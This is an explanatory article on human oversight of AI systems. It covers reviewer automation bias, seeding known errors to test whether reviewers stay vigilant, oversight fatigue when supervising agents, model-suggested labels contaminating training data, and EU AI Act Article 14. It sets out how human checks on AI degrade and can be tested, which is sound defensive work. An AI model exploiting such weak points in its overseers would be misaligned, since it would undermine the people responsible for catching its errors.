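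Agreement between the reviewers and the model may rise because the reviewers have become more accurate or the items easier. It may also rise because the reviewers are seeing the model's verdict or using a similar model to produce their own. Seeded errors help to separate these cases. If the reviewers catch at least the same share of seeded errors as before, the rise in agreement may be harmless. If they catch a smaller share, the second review is failing.

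Mitchell and colleagues suggest other signs to watch for in people who supervise AI agents. Reviewers may approve just as often while spending less time on each item, spend no more time on complicated plans than on simple ones, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign has innocent explanations, such as practice making people faster, so it is a reason to plant more errors but doesn't prove carelessness.

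Such monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Reviewers can learn to satisfy a measure without working better, for example by disagreeing more when they know that managers count disagreements. It therefore makes sense for someone other than the reviewers to do the monitoring. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs in real time from people who study the system's results over days or weeks and can change how it works.

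### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the decline is built into how developers design agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as a machine becomes able to do more, so they are least prepared when it fails.

Agents make reviewing harder in several ways. Users must pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's actions is accurate and safe. They have to review long, fast-changing records of plans, tool calls and messages. The agent also interrupts them for permission so often that many stop reading what they approve. As users hand over more of the work, they may lose the skills needed to judge it, and beginners may never acquire those skills.

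The paper's remedies cover both the software and how employers organise the work. An agent could present all the changes in a logical unit of work together, instead of asking about each step. Automatic checks could handle anything that needs no judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also stop people from reviewing output they benefit from, and drop productivity targets that reward quick approval. When a reviewer misses seeded errors, the employer could give them a break or more training.

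Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that need a person's permission. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The work is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Some of its evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own boredom and from a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures how many of an agent's errors people catch over time.

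An employer could test the argument by seeding errors at the beginning and end of shifts, and again after several months. It could also compare people who rotate to unassisted work with people who do not, to see whether rotation preserves their skill. Both groups would need many seeded errors for the results to be precise, as explained above.

### When copied labels become training data

A reviewer's mistake can have effects beyond the item reviewed if the label goes into a training set. Many organisations use pre-annotation, in which a model suggests labels and people correct them. They often then judge label quality by how much two annotators agree. Beck and colleagues warn that this measure can overestimate quality when both annotators saw the same suggestions. They also cite earlier work in which errors from pre-annotation were more systematic than the errors people make alone.

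The invented example can show how this happens if two people each label all 1,000 items. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. In the second column, each person sees the model's suggestion and accepts it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed with it.

| | Both label blind | Both see the model's suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labels on which the two people agree | 680 | 790 |
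| Agreed labels that are wrong | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong agreed labels that copy the model's error | 4 | 36 |

Agreement rises from 68 to 79 per cent when labellers see the old model's suggestions, but about 6 per cent of the agreed labels are wrong with or without them. Most of the wrong labels from blind labelling are scattered human mistakes, which partly cancel out when a model learns from many examples. With suggestions, four-fifths of the wrong labels repeat the old model's errors, and a new model trained on them will tend to learn those errors.

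Copied labels also spoil evaluation. If people always accept a model's suggestions, the model will score 100 per cent against their labels even if it is right only 90 per cent of the time. An organisation should keep a test set that people have labelled blind, and measure agreement between annotators on blind labels only. For all other labels, it should record which model made the suggestion, whether the annotator saw it, and what the annotator had decided beforehand, so that it can later separate independent labels from copies.

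### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law addresses automation bias by name. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware that they may accept the output automatically or trust it too much. Those people must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider can build these measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation that uses it to take.

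None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new start dates in July 2026. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

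Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a modest goal for a law about oversight. Dror calls the belief that people can remove their biases by willpower a fallacy, and the physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did much worse when the model's advice was wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context of its use. An organisation could warn its reviewers about automation bias and still put the model's verdict at the top of every page. It would get better evidence that its oversight works by having reviewers record a verdict before they see the model's and by planting known errors for them to find, although Article 14 mentions neither practice.

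The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The text doesn't specify whether the second person may know what the first decided. Both people start from the system's match, so each check is model-first.

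In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared an unknown offender's face with possible matches, each with a randomly assigned similarity score. They judged faces with higher scores to look more like the offender, and 74 per cent identified an innocent person as the offender, though the scores need not explain all of those errors. Two people who see the same misleading score may well make the same mistake. In the invented example, two people who see the model's verdict both confirm 36 of its 100 errors, while two blind reviewers, who don't see it, both make the same mistake on only four. Hiding the similarity score and mixing the suggested face with others would make the two verifiers' judgments more like those of blind reviewers.
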